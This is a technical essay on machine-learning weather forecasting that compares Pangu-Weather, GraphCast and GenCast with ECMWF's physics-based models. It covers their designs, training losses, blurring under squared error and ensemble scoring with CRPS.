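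In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (February 2021), Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues wrote that neural networks might one day make physics-based models obsolete, but that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. One of their concerns was that weather records contain few extreme events. For example, rain heavier than 25 mm an hour falls fewer than ten times a decade at any one place in Germany. They also thought a successful network would probably need some prior knowledge built in, such as physical constraints.

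Two models published in February 2022 came much closer to the IFS. Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, spread 5,882 nodes over the globe, each exchanging information with its neighbours in nine rounds. The network forecast six quantities at 13 heights on a 1-degree grid, or about five million values, 50 to 2,000 times as many as the best earlier networks. Keisler trained it on its errors over up to 12 consecutive six-hour steps so that it would learn to limit errors that build up over three days. Training took 5.5 days on one graphics processor and cost about $370. The forecasts were generally more accurate than those of the main American physics-based model and less accurate than ECMWF's.

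The other model, FourCastNet, came from a team led by the chipmaker NVIDIA and was the first network to forecast global weather on ERA5's 0.25-degree grid. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, found that it was about as accurate as the IFS for three days and less accurate after that.

### How Pangu-Weather works

Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November 2022, and *Nature* published the work the next year. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons why earlier networks had trailed physics-based forecasts. The networks treated the atmosphere as flat maps, and they needed too many steps to reach long lead times.

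Pangu-Weather therefore treats height as a third dimension. It takes in five quantities at 13 heights and four more at the surface, about 72 million values in all. It groups neighbouring values into 521,280 blocks, each covering 4 by 4 grid points and, above the surface, two adjacent heights. The network represents each block as a list of numbers.

The network is a transformer. In each layer, it updates every block with a weighted average of information from other blocks, and during training it learns how to set the weights. Comparing every block with every other would take about 270 billion comparisons per layer. Pangu-Weather instead compares blocks only within small windows of up to 144. Each new layer shifts the windows by half their size, so information gradually spreads across the globe. Within a window, the calculation is

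output = softmax(QKᵀ / √D + B) V

where the network computes the tables Q, K and V from the blocks. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each block is to each other block, and dividing by √D, where D is the length of the lists, keeps the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and these weights average the information in V. The term B adjusts the scores according to the blocks' positions.

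In the standard design, B depends only on the position of one block relative to another, so the same values apply over the tropics and the Arctic, and near the ground and in the stratosphere. This suits photographs better than the Earth, where a 0.25-degree cell is about 28 km wide at the equator but only 14 km wide at 60 degrees north, and typical winds and temperatures change with latitude and height. Bi and colleagues gave each band of latitude and height its own B, which all longitudes share. The first layer therefore has about 527 times as many position values as the standard design, and the team found that training converged faster with them. These position terms are the main knowledge of the Earth built into the network, which has no equations of motion and no rule that conserves mass.

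The second change reduces the number of steps. Errors grow during a rollout because chaos magnifies any error already present and because every step adds an error of the network's own. Roughly,

error after a step = g × error before it + m

where g is the growth due to chaos and m is the network's new error. Longer steps leave the total growth due to chaos about the same but add m fewer times. Each m is larger, because the weather a day ahead is harder to predict than the weather an hour ahead, but the exchange still pays off. In a test on forecasts for March 2018, accuracy collapsed when the team reached seven days through 168 one-hour steps. It held up much better with seven 24-hour steps.

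Bi and colleagues trained four separate networks to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. For any lead time, the system uses the longest steps that fit. A 23-hour forecast, for example, takes three 6-hour steps, one 3-hour step and two 1-hour steps. A 71-hour forecast needs eight steps and a 72-hour forecast only three, so for some quantities the shorter forecast is clearly less accurate.

The scheme also saves memory in training. FourCastNet's developers trained it on two steps in a row, which doubles the memory a network needs and so limits its size. Pangu-Weather's networks each train on a single step. The team did not use steps longer than 24 hours because they made the networks much harder to train.

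### Pangu-Weather against the IFS

The team trained Pangu-Weather on hourly ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, used 2019 to tune it and tested it mainly on 2018. Each of the four networks trained for 16 days on 192 graphics processors. The trained model produces a 24-hour forecast in 1.4 seconds on one processor.

The table compares errors in five-day forecasts of Z500. These errors are usually given as height multiplied by gravity, and the last column converts them to metres. The WeatherBench figures cover 2017 and 2018, while the FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather figures cover only 2018.

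| Five-day forecast | RMSE (m²/s²) | RMSE (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weather for the calendar week | 816 | 83 |
| WeatherBench's simple neural network, 2020 | 757 | 77 |
| IFS on a 310 km grid | 743 | 76 |
| FourCastNet, February 2022 | 484.5 | 49 |
| IFS on a 210 km grid | 463 | 47 |
| Operational IFS | 333.7 | 34 |
| Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | 296.7 | 30 |

In 2020 a simple network was about as accurate as a physics-based model on a 310 km grid. FourCastNet was about as accurate as one on a 210 km grid, and averaging 100 slightly different FourCastNet runs reduced its error only slightly. Pangu-Weather's error was 39% lower than FourCastNet's and 11% lower than that of the operational IFS. Five-day errors in temperature near the ground were 2.00 degrees for FourCastNet, 1.75 for the IFS and 1.53 for Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather also located the centres of 88 tropical cyclones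 more accurately, with an average error of 196 km at five days against 272 km for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. It was poor at predicting their strength, often forecasting a central pressure 50 hectopascals too high, which Bi and colleagues traced to ERA5's underestimates of cyclone intensity.

These tests favoured Pangu-Weather because the team both started it from ERA5 and scored it against ERA5. ERA5's starting states include later observations, which can lower RMSE by up to about 5%, so they are unlikely to account for the whole 11% lead.

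Ben Bouallègue and colleagues removed both advantages. They started Pangu-Weather and the IFS from the same operational analysis and scored both against later operational analyses. They tested summer 2022 and the following winter, both outside the years used to train and tune Pangu-Weather. In the winter test over the Northern Hemisphere, the 11% lead disappeared, and Pangu-Weather's RMSE was about the same as the IFS's at lead times beyond three days. Even so, Pangu-Weather had matched one of the world's best physics-based models from starting states unlike those in its training data.

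The ECMWF team also checked whether Pangu-Weather owed its low RMSE to smooth forecasts. Its maps lacked fine detail, but its large-scale patterns varied about as much as those of the IFS, and the maps did not become smoother with lead time. Pangu-Weather probably avoided further smoothing because its networks train on forecasts of at most a day ahead, when the outcome is still fairly certain. The average of ECMWF's 50 ensemble members does become smoother with lead time, and it had the lowest RMSE of all.

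Pangu-Weather had some weaknesses that RMSE did not capture. Its forecasts drifted away from the real average conditions, and this bias grew almost steadily with lead time. Its two-day summer forecasts of Z500 were worse than those of the IFS because errors grew quickly over the central Arctic. For tropical cyclones in 2018, the ECMWF team found no significant difference in position errors between the two models, whereas Pangu-Weather had a large lead in Huawei's test. Pangu-Weather also made the storms too weak. Of 107 observed storms, 86 were still present in the five-day IFS forecasts and 61 in Pangu-Weather's. Nearly all the additional storms it lost were weaker ones.

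The two systems otherwise behaved similarly. The daily errors in their six-day forecasts for Europe had a correlation of 0.54, and both made very poor forecasts for 6 February 2023. The ECMWF team took this as a sign that a learned model is about as sensitive to chaos as a physics-based one.

Bi and colleagues quoted the 2021 warning by Schultz and colleagues about fundamental breakthroughs and replied that the breakthrough had come much earlier than expected. It had taken 21 months. They were right about the step from today's weather to next week's, but Schultz and colleagues had asked whether networks could replace the whole chain from raw observations to finished forecast, and Pangu-Weather still depends on data assimilation for its starting state. Schultz and colleagues also expected that a network would need physical constraints, but Pangu-Weather succeeded without any. Their concern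 about extremes holds up better, because Pangu-Weather forecasts cyclones that are too weak.

### What the timing can establish

The dates seem to favour the data explanation. Meteorologists have scored forecasts objectively for generations, but physics-based forecasts gained only about a day of useful lead time per decade. ECMWF published the full ERA5 record from 1979 in January 2019, and less than four years later a learned model matched the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model.

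The gains also came quickly. Bi and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts were as accurate as those FourCastNet made more than 36 hours closer to the date being forecast. At a day per decade, physics-based models would take about 15 years to gain as much, but these two networks appeared nine months apart. This comparison favours the networks, because catching up is easier than leading and networks trained on ERA5 benefit from decades of progress in physics-based modelling.

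An archive can only speed up a method that learns from it, so this one could have been important even though physics modellers also had it and did not make a similar leap. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), whose model improved on Pangu-Weather's scores a month later, points out that physics-based forecasting gains accuracy from more computing but cannot directly use past weather to improve the model.

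A more serious objection is that ERA-Interim had been available since 2009 without any such leap. Dueben and Bauer first tried to forecast 6 or 24 hours ahead in a single step and had little success. They then switched from ERA-Interim to ERA5 because it had hourly data, and their results improved significantly.

Later work suggests that this is weaker evidence for ERA5's importance than it looks. Keisler got better forecasts with 6-hour steps than with 3-hour steps, and used a 1-degree grid, which is coarser than ERA-Interim's 79 km, so the older archive was detailed enough for a model of this kind. Dueben and Bauer's trouble with long steps probably came from their small network. They also had more examples than FourCastNet, with 67,200 hourly states against 54,020, although theirs came from less than eight years of weather and FourCastNet's from 37.

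Computing power is a strong rival explanation. WeatherBench provided ERA5 on coarse grids partly because the graphics processors of 2020 struggled with finer ones. Pathak and colleagues estimated that an earlier 19-layer network would need 83 gigabytes of memory for each training example on the full 0.25-degree grid, while FourCastNet needed about 10. Keisler gives credit to a processor that had 40 gigabytes of memory, when earlier teams had between 11 and 32. The three models of 2022 also used very different amounts of computing, which the table gives in hours on NVIDIA's A100 processor. Pangu-Weather trained on slower V100s, so the table converts its hours using the two processors' peak speeds.

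| Model | ERA5 data used for training | Values in one state | Training, in A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's | 36 years, every 3 hours | 5 million | 132 |
| FourCastNet | 37 years, every 6 hours | 21 million | 1,024 |
| Pangu-Weather | 39 years, every hour | 72 million | about 113,000 |

ECMWF's archive and the standard scores stayed the same between February and November 2022, while the five-day error fell by 39% from FourCastNet to Pangu-Weather. The improvement came from a better design, about 110 times as much computing and fuller use of the same archive. Computing still limited Pangu-Weather, whose accuracy was rising when the team ended training after 100 passes through the data, the most its budget allowed. But with a good design, Keisler's $370 model came close to ECMWF's forecasts.

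More processors also make it quicker to try out a design. In *FourCastNet*, a later paper on the same model, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) spread the training over 3,072 processors and finished in 67 minutes. The time saved was in training the network, since scoring its forecasts was already quick, though a supporter of the checking explanation could count the shorter training as faster feedback.

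The network designs were new as well. Transformers for images date from 2020, and Keisler's model builds on a 2021 graph network for simulating physical systems. Wissner-Gross found that in famous AI advances the algorithm was usually old and the dataset new. Weather does not clearly fit that pattern. When Pangu-Weather appeared, the full ERA5 record was almost four years old and image transformers were about two, although neural networks in general had existed for decades. Keisler could not say how much the graph design had helped, because the project's many small experiments did not isolate the effect of each choice.

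Easier checking may also help explain the timing, because WeatherBench was published two years before Keisler's model and FourCastNet. Rasp and colleagues argued that shared benchmarks, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, speed up a field by making methods comparable and encouraging competition. Weather services had long had such scores, but machine-learning researchers had no ready-made test. Keisler took rival networks' scores from the WeatherBench website, and Pangu-Weather's developers also ran their model on the benchmark. But all three teams trained on finer ERA5 data than WeatherBench supplied, which they obtained separately, so they used the benchmark mainly as a source of scores to beat. For newcomers, WeatherBench supplied ERA5 data and scoring rules together, so its release made both data and checking easier to get.

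Meteorologists had objective scoring and a long archive for years before any rapid progress, so neither was sufficient. The full ERA5 archive, the benchmark, larger processors and new network designs all arrived within about four years, so the dates alone cannot establish how much ERA5 contributed or whether it was necessary. Training Keisler's model on ERA-Interim would be a direct test. If it did nearly as well as the original, the delay until 2022 would be due mostly to networks and computing. If it did much worse, much of the progress would be due to ERA5's better estimates of past weather.

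## GraphCast: learning from 39 years of weather

GraphCast appeared a month after Pangu-Weather and trained on the same years of ERA5, 1979 to 2017. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* that GraphCast was more accurate than Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of 252 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. A longer or denser record cannot explain the improvement, because GraphCast trained on four states a day and Pangu-Weather on all 24. The models differ in their networks, in how fully each state describes the atmosphere, and in how the developers scored the model during training.

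### From two past states to the next

GraphCast takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each state contains five quantities at the surface and six at each of 37 heights, for all 1,038,240 points of the 0.25-degree grid, or about 236 million values. That is more than three times as many as in Pangu-Weather. GraphCast also takes in information that doesn't need to be forecast, such as the time of day, the season, the incoming sunlight and the height of the ground.

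Like Keisler's model, GraphCast is a graph neural network, in which nodes exchange information along links called edges. Its nodes form a mesh of triangles around the globe. The developers built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split each triangle into four smaller ones and moved the new corners out onto the sphere, then repeated both steps five more times. The finest mesh has 40,962 nodes, about one for every 25 grid points. The nodes are evenly spaced, whereas the points of a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles.

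The developers also kept the edges of the coarser meshes, so edge lengths range from about 110 km to about 7,000 km. Information moves only one edge per layer of the network, so with the shortest edges alone, GraphCast's 16 layers could carry it about 1,800 km. A jet stream of 100 metres per second carries air farther than that in six hours. The long edges let information cross the globe within the 16 layers.

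Each forecast step begins with the encoder, which gathers the values at nearby grid points into each mesh node and stores them there as a list of 512 numbers. The processor then runs the 16 layers of message passing. In each layer, every edge produces a message from the two nodes it joins, and every node adds up the messages it receives:

message = f(edge, sender, receiver)

new node = old node + g(old node, sum of messages)

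Here f and g are small trained neural networks, and each layer has its own pair. The decoder then passes the result back to the grid, where each point draws on the three mesh nodes around it. The decoder outputs the predicted change in the weather over six hours, which the program adds to the current state.

GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, far fewer than the roughly 13 trillion values in the 56,980 states it trained on. Each layer applies the same f and g at every node, so storms in different oceans adjust the same weights, and a short global record can supply many local examples. Pangu-Weather shares less across locations because it learns separate position terms for each band of latitude and height.

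### The training loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. GraphCast's loss is a weighted squared error against ERA5:

L = average over start dates, steps and grid points of Σⱼ aᵢ sⱼ wⱼ (pᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

where pᵢⱼ is the predicted value of quantity j at grid point i, and xᵢⱼ is ERA5's value for the same moment. The factor aᵢ is the area of the grid cell, as in a global RMSE. The factor sⱼ puts quantities with different units on one scale, by dividing by the variance of their six-hour changes. Suppose temperature at some height typically changes by 2 degrees in six hours, and the height of a pressure surface by 30 metres. An error of 1 degree and an error of 15 metres then count equally, at 0.25 each.

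The developers chose the factor wⱼ, which sets how much each quantity matters. Above the surface, they made it proportional to air pressure, so a scaled error at 1,000 hectopascals, near the ground, counts 20 times as much as an equally large one at 50 hectopascals, about 20 km up. They gave surface temperature a weight of 1, and surface wind, pressure and rain 0.1 each.

The developers trained GraphCast on single six-hour steps for the first 300,000 updates of the weights. But a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and the network soon works entirely from its own predictions, which contain errors of a kind that ERA5 does not. The developers therefore ended the training with 11,000 updates on rollouts. They started with two steps and added one every 1,000 updates until they reached 12 steps, or three days, with the loss averaged over all the steps. An error at step 12 depends on the 11 steps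 before it, so the training program traces the error back through all 12 steps when it adjusts the weights. The full training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 processors.

Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on longer rollouts improved its forecasts at long lead times but reduced accuracy somewhat at short ones. FuXi, a learned model from 2023, avoids this trade-off by chaining three networks tuned separately for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. GraphCast's training archive was the same for long and short rollouts, so the improvement at long lead times came from extending the score to cover longer forecasts. This is the kind of gain we would expect if checking drives progress.

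### A check that contains the answer

The loss is a fully automatic check. A program computes it without any information about how the forecast was made, and could apply the same formula to a physics-based forecast or a guess. The check also takes little computation to repeat. The first phase of training ran one forecast at a time on each of the 32 processors and made 9.6 million comparisons, so each archived state served as the answer about 170 times.

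Reinforcement learning also relies on automatic checks but uses them differently. Suppose GraphCast predicted 12 °C at one place and the temperature turned out to be 13 °C. The squared error is 1, and its slope is 2 × (12 − 13) = −2, so raising the prediction will reduce the error. The training program calculates a slope for all 236 million values at once. In reinforcement learning, the model would instead make several attempts, say 11.5 and 12.4, and receive scores of −2.25 and −0.36. It would then shift towards attempts like 12.4 without ever receiving the figure 13. If all 236 million values shared a single score, there would also be no direct way to tell which of them had raised or lowered it.

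The long rollouts make GraphCast's training a little more like reinforcement learning. From the second step onwards, the network works partly from its own predictions, and the loss scores the resulting forecasts. Rollouts therefore give the network new inputs, slightly wrong states that never occurred in ERA5, but the correct answer at every step still comes from that archive.

The check on GraphCast's forecasts is itself stored data, so we can't tell from GraphCast's success alone whether the checking or the data mattered more. But developers can change the loss without changing the data, and they had a reason to try this because GraphCast's maps were smooth.

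### The 2018 test

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that ECMWF's physics-based system makes on a 9 km grid. They fixed GraphCast's design using data up to 2017 and tested it on 2018, though they also retrained it on later years for later tests. The test covered 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 lead times, one every 12 hours up to ten days, or 1,380 targets in all. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90.3% of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. On Z500 its RMSE was about 7 to 14% lower, depending on lead time. In another version of the work, with 2,760 targets, Lam and colleagues put the share at 89.3%.

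These percentages rest on less independent evidence than the number of targets suggests, because temperatures at neighbouring heights rise and fall together, and a model that does well at five days will usually do well at five and a half. Forecasts from the roughly 730 start times, two a day, are also correlated, since a poor forecast today is often followed by a poor one tomorrow. The team adjusted for this in its statistical test by treating the 730 forecasts as equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the target.

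HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. Without the targets at 50 hectopascals, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the remaining 1,280. Without those at 100 hectopascals too, the share rises to 99.7% of 1,180. In DeepMind's announcement, Lam and colleagues present the 99.7% as the result for the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where most weather happens. GraphCast's training loss gave the least weight to the heights where HRES did better. This is what we would expect under the checking explanation, though the stratosphere may also be harder for the network for some other reason.

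To compare the systems fairly, the team scored GraphCast against ERA5, and HRES against the states from which later HRES forecasts started, so that both began with no error. WeatherBench 2 also gives each system its own reference data. But this means the two systems' RMSEs are measured against different references. ERA5 comes from a model with a 31 km grid, so it probably contains less fine detail than the HRES states, and fine detail is the hardest part to predict. This may favour GraphCast a little. ECMWF's later test of Pangu-Weather avoided the problem by scoring both systems against the same operational analyses.

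The team also started GraphCast's forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00, because ERA5's midnight and noon states include extra hours of later observations, which can lower RMSE by up to 5%. That would have been a large advantage relative to GraphCast's 7 to 14% lead. Lead times were multiples of 12 hours, so the weather they predicted was also at 06:00 or 18:00. HRES forecasts from those hours are available only up to 3.75 days, so for longer lead times the team used HRES forecasts from midnight and noon, which leaves a small jump in the curves.

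### How squared error rewards blurred maps

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short proof that squared error favours smooth maps. Take a quantity whose departures from normal have a typical size of 1. Let σ be the typical size of the departures in the forecast, and ρ the correlation between forecast and outcome. The expected squared error is

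σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the forecast is perfect, ρ is 1 and the best size is the real one. If the weather is only partly predictable, ρ is below 1, and the lowest error goes to a forecast whose departures are too small. The table shows how much a forecaster gains by shrinking the departures in this way, without learning anything more about the weather.

| Correlation with outcome (ρ) | RMSE with realistic departures | RMSE with departures shrunk to ρ | Reduction |
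|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 29% |

The gain from shrinking is small while a forecast is good. At a correlation of 0.6, the conventional limit of a useful forecast, the gain is about as large as GraphCast's lead over HRES on Z500. Shrinking could therefore account for much of a model's advantage late in a forecast.

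Small features are blurred the most, because they are the hardest to place. Meteorologists call the problem the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as two errors and a missing storm as one. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the error for a wave of amplitude A, such as a row of alternating warm and cool bands. If the forecast shifts the wave by an angle δ, where 360 degrees is a full wavelength, the mean squared error is A²(1 − cos δ). Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, which is smaller once the shift exceeds 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength. That is about 33 km for bands 200 km apart and about 1,300 km for a planetary wave 8,000 km long.

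Subich and colleagues measured the blurring in GraphCast's five-day forecasts. The forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy of the real variations at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at finer scales, although the model's grid points are at most 28 km apart. The team also found that a coarser version of GraphCast learned to smooth 400-km temperature patterns before it learned to predict them. Smoothing then increased at the longer lead times once the rollouts began. HRES does not blur this way because its equations carry small features forward even when those features are in the wrong place.

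To test whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead over HRES, Lam and colleagues fitted a blurring filter to each system, choosing the one that gave the lowest RMSE against that system's own reference data. With both forecasts filtered, GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, compared with 90.3% without the filters. Blurring therefore explains few of the wins, though it may explain part of their size. However, the filters treat every place alike, while a network can smooth heavily around a storm with an uncertain path and leave a predictable region sharp. HRES may therefore have gained less from its filter than GraphCast had already gained from learning to smooth during training.

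Subich and colleagues then changed the loss. At any one scale, the squared error splits into two parts:

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The term (σ − 1)² measures departures of the wrong size, and 2σ(1 − ρ) measures departures in the wrong place. The second term shrinks with σ, so weakening the forecast lowers it. The team replaced its σ with the larger of σ² and 1, so that weakening the forecast below the right strength no longer lowers the term. They started from a version of GraphCast that DeepMind had already adapted to ECMWF's operational starting states for 2016 to 2021, and trained it further on the same data with the new loss. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of similar size from scratch.

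In tests on 2022 weather, retraining reduced the finest scale at which forecasts of five days or longer behaved realistically from 1,250 km to about 160 km. Below that scale, the longest forecasts contained slightly too much variation. The original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, and this error grew with lead time. The retrained model matched the cyclone strength in ECMWF's starting states, where cyclones are also somewhat too weak. Five days ahead of Hurricane Ian, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but only the retrained one gave it a realistic strength. Over the season, both versions had the same position errors.

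If abundant data drives progress, changing only the scoring should make little difference. That was true for storm positions but not for storm strength. The archive already contained strong storms and sharp fronts, but the original loss favored forecasts that left them out. The archive still limits what a better loss can recover, since ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds and rain. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) reports that GraphCast's threshold for the heaviest 5% of monsoon rain was more than 9 mm a day below satellite-based estimates. The paper attributes this to smoothing, but ERA5's underestimates of the heaviest rain could produce the same pattern, so the two causes would need separate tests.

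### Cyclone tracks, atmospheric rivers and extreme heat

Lam and colleagues also tested GraphCast on three kinds of severe weather that its loss function does not specifically target. For tropical cyclones, they used a tracking program to locate each storm in the forecasts from pressure, wind and the heights of pressure surfaces, then compared the results with ECMWF's published tracks. GraphCast had a lower median position error, with a significant advantage between 18 hours and 4.75 days ahead. Blurring does little harm to track forecasts because winds on scales of thousands of kilometres steer the storms.

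Atmospheric rivers are narrow bands of moist air that carry most of the water vapour leaving the tropics, and they can cause floods. Meteorologists locate them by multiplying wind by humidity and adding up the result through the depth of the atmosphere. GraphCast's error in this quantity was about 25% lower than HRES's at short lead times and about 10% lower at long ones. GraphCast predicts wind and humidity separately, so its training loss did not include their product.

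For extreme heat, the team tested whether the forecasts identified temperatures in the top 2% for the place, month and time of day. They measured precision, the share of warnings that proved right, and recall, the share of hot events that had a warning. GraphCast did better than HRES at five and ten days ahead, while HRES did better at 12 hours. Before counting warnings, the team multiplied the forecasts' departures from normal by a range of factors, so a forecast that understated extremes could still score well if its hottest forecasts fell on the hottest days.

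*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* takes this idea further by converting each single forecast into a range of possible outcomes before scoring it. For every place, quantity and lead time, the method fits the ranges that best match the weather that followed the 2020 forecasts, requiring that a higher forecast never lead to a lower range. A model that always understates strong winds is therefore not penalized, as long as its stronger forecasts go with stronger winds. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, ahead of HRES.

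This is good evidence that the learned models hold more information about extremes than their smooth maps suggest. But a user who reads the wind speed directly from a raw forecast still gets an understated figure. The comparison also used a grid of 1.5 degrees, about 170 km, which is too coarse to show the core of a cyclone.

### Dependence on assimilated data

Lam and colleagues do not present GraphCast as a replacement for traditional forecasting, and they state that their approach depends critically on large quantities of high-quality data, which physics-based systems have produced by assimilating observations. Like Pangu-Weather, GraphCast also needs data assimilation for its starting states.

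The quality of the archive may matter as much as its length. The team added the years 1959 to 1978 to the training data, lengthening the record by about half, and gained little. The original 39 years may already have been enough for a network of this size, or the older years may have been too inaccurate to help. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed both the length and the average quality of the record.

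## GenCast: the same archive, a different score

Retraining GraphCast with a modified squared error made its storms realistically strong, but it still produced a single forecast. Anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast also needs to know how likely other outcomes are, so weather services run ensembles of many forecasts. Between 2023 and 2025, Google DeepMind and ECMWF built learned models that produce ensembles, training them largely on the same years of ERA5 as GraphCast but with a different training objective.

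### Scoring a range of outcomes

Meteorologists commonly score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For one place and time, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over all possible draws. The term E|X − y| measures how far the forecast typically is from the outcome, and E|X − X′| measures how far apart its own draws typically are. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast with no spread, CRPS is just the absolute error.

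If an ensemble has two members, 11 °C and 15 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 12 °C, the members miss by 1 and 3 degrees, or 2 on average. The traditional calculation of the spread compares every member with every member, including itself, which gives differences of 0, 4, 4 and 0. Their average is 2, and subtracting half of that from the average miss gives a CRPS of 2 − 1 = 1.

The "fair" version leaves out the comparisons of a member with itself, because it treats the two members as a sample from a larger forecast. The average difference is then 4, and subtracting half of that from the average miss gives a score of 2 − 2 = 0. If the temperature had been 18 °C, the members would have missed by 7 and 3 degrees, and the fair score would be 5 − 2 = 3. Developers who train with very small ensembles use the fair version or something close to it, because training on the traditional score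 tends to give small ensembles too little spread.

The fair score is perfect whenever the outcome falls between the two members. Scattering the members as widely as possible is still a poor strategy because the model draws each one independently. Two widely scattered members often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it, and the penalty for those misses outweighs the gain from the cases where they land on opposite sides.

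A blurred forecast does not get the best CRPS either. The table gives the average CRPS per town for four forecasts of the storm in the earlier example, which will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of two towns.

| Forecast for each town | E\|X − y\| | ½ E\|X − X′\| | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 (the blurred forecast) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always 20 in one town and 0 in the other | 10 | 0 | 10 |
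| 0 or 20, equally likely | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 or 40, equally likely | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Squared error favors the blurred forecast over one that picks a town. Under CRPS, those two forecasts tie, and a forecast that gives the true odds scores better than both. It also scores better than one that exaggerates the storm.

### Proper scores

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they really believe. In Gneiting's terms, a score is proper if, for any best assessment G, a forecaster's expected penalty for publishing G is no higher than for publishing any other forecast F. It is strictly proper if G is always the only forecast with the lowest expected penalty.

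CRPS is strictly proper, and an equivalent formula shows why. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and G(z) the true probability. CRPS is the squared gap between F(z) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, added up over all values of z. Averaged over the outcomes that G produces, this becomes

expected CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

The second integral depends only on how uncertain the weather is, so no forecaster can reduce it. The first is zero only when F equals G. In the storm example, the second integral is 5, and the blurred forecast adds 5 through the first.

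CRPS scores each place separately, so it does not test whether each member forms a sensible map. If a model gave each of the two towns an independent 50% chance of a storm, a quarter of its members would have storms in both towns and a quarter would have none, but it would still score 5.

CRPS also identifies the honest forecast only on average, over many cases. ERA5 records one outcome for each starting state, not the range of weather that could have followed. *ArchesWeatherGen*, which describes another learned ensemble model, notes that the record since 1979 nevertheless has enough samples for a model to learn that range and apply it to new starting states. A network can do this because it uses the same weights for every date, so it can learn the range from what followed similar situations. Training with a proper score therefore requires an archive with many cases.

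### How GenCast makes an ensemble

GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) first described it, and *Nature* published a revised account a year later. The model predicts 84 maps on the 0.25-degree grid, or about 87 million values, from the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier. Each step advances the forecast by 12 hours, so 30 steps make a 15-day forecast.

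The team chose a 12-hour step to match ERA5's assimilation windows. States within one window differ less than states in neighbouring windows. A 12-hour step always crosses into a new window, while a 6-hour step would do so in only some training examples.

To train GenCast, the developers take a recorded 12-hour change in the weather, add random noise to it, and have the network recover the original from the noisy version and the two preceding weather states. They score the result with a squared error that weights heights and grid cells much as GraphCast's loss does. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 stages, which takes 39 runs of the network for each 12-hour step. Repeating the process with different starting noise produces the other members of the ensemble.

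Squared error still favours averages here, but the averages move closer to a single outcome as the noise falls. For the town that will have winds of either 0 or 20, one run might start with a noisy value of 30, where the noise has a typical size of 40. That value is only slightly more likely if the true wind is 20, so the best estimate under squared error is 11.2. Later in the run, the noise has a typical size of 10 and the noisy value is 17, which makes the best estimate 16.0. With noise of size 4 and a value of 18, it is 20.0. Another run would end at 0, so the ensemble contains both outcomes.

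GenCast's training therefore never uses CRPS. The developers kept squared error, applied it to a different task, and used CRPS to test the result.

### GenCast against ECMWF's ensemble

In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained the final GenCast model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They compared 50 GenCast members with the 50 perturbed members of ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of quantity, height and lead time, and on 99.6% of those beyond 36 hours. Its largest gains, of 10 to 30%, were often in the first three to five days. The team left rain out of the main results because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall data.

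The 1,320 targets overlap heavily, as Price and colleagues acknowledge, and the test scored each system against its own reference data, as the GraphCast test did. Each reference was a single best estimate of the weather, so the scoring gave no credit for representing uncertainty about the starting state. This probably helped GenCast a little in the first hours, because its members all start from the same state and ENS members do not. DeepMind later adapted GenCast to ECMWF's operational starting states and scored it and ENS against the same operational record for 2023, and GenCast kept its advantage.

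An ensemble is well calibrated if its spread matches its errors. The usual test divides the spread by the RMSE of the ensemble's average, with a small correction for the number of members, and a ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is overconfident. GenCast's ratio was usually just under 1, and ENS was about as well calibrated. A second test ranks each outcome among the 50 members. In a well-calibrated ensemble, all 51 possible ranks are equally likely, and GenCast's ranks were close to evenly distributed.

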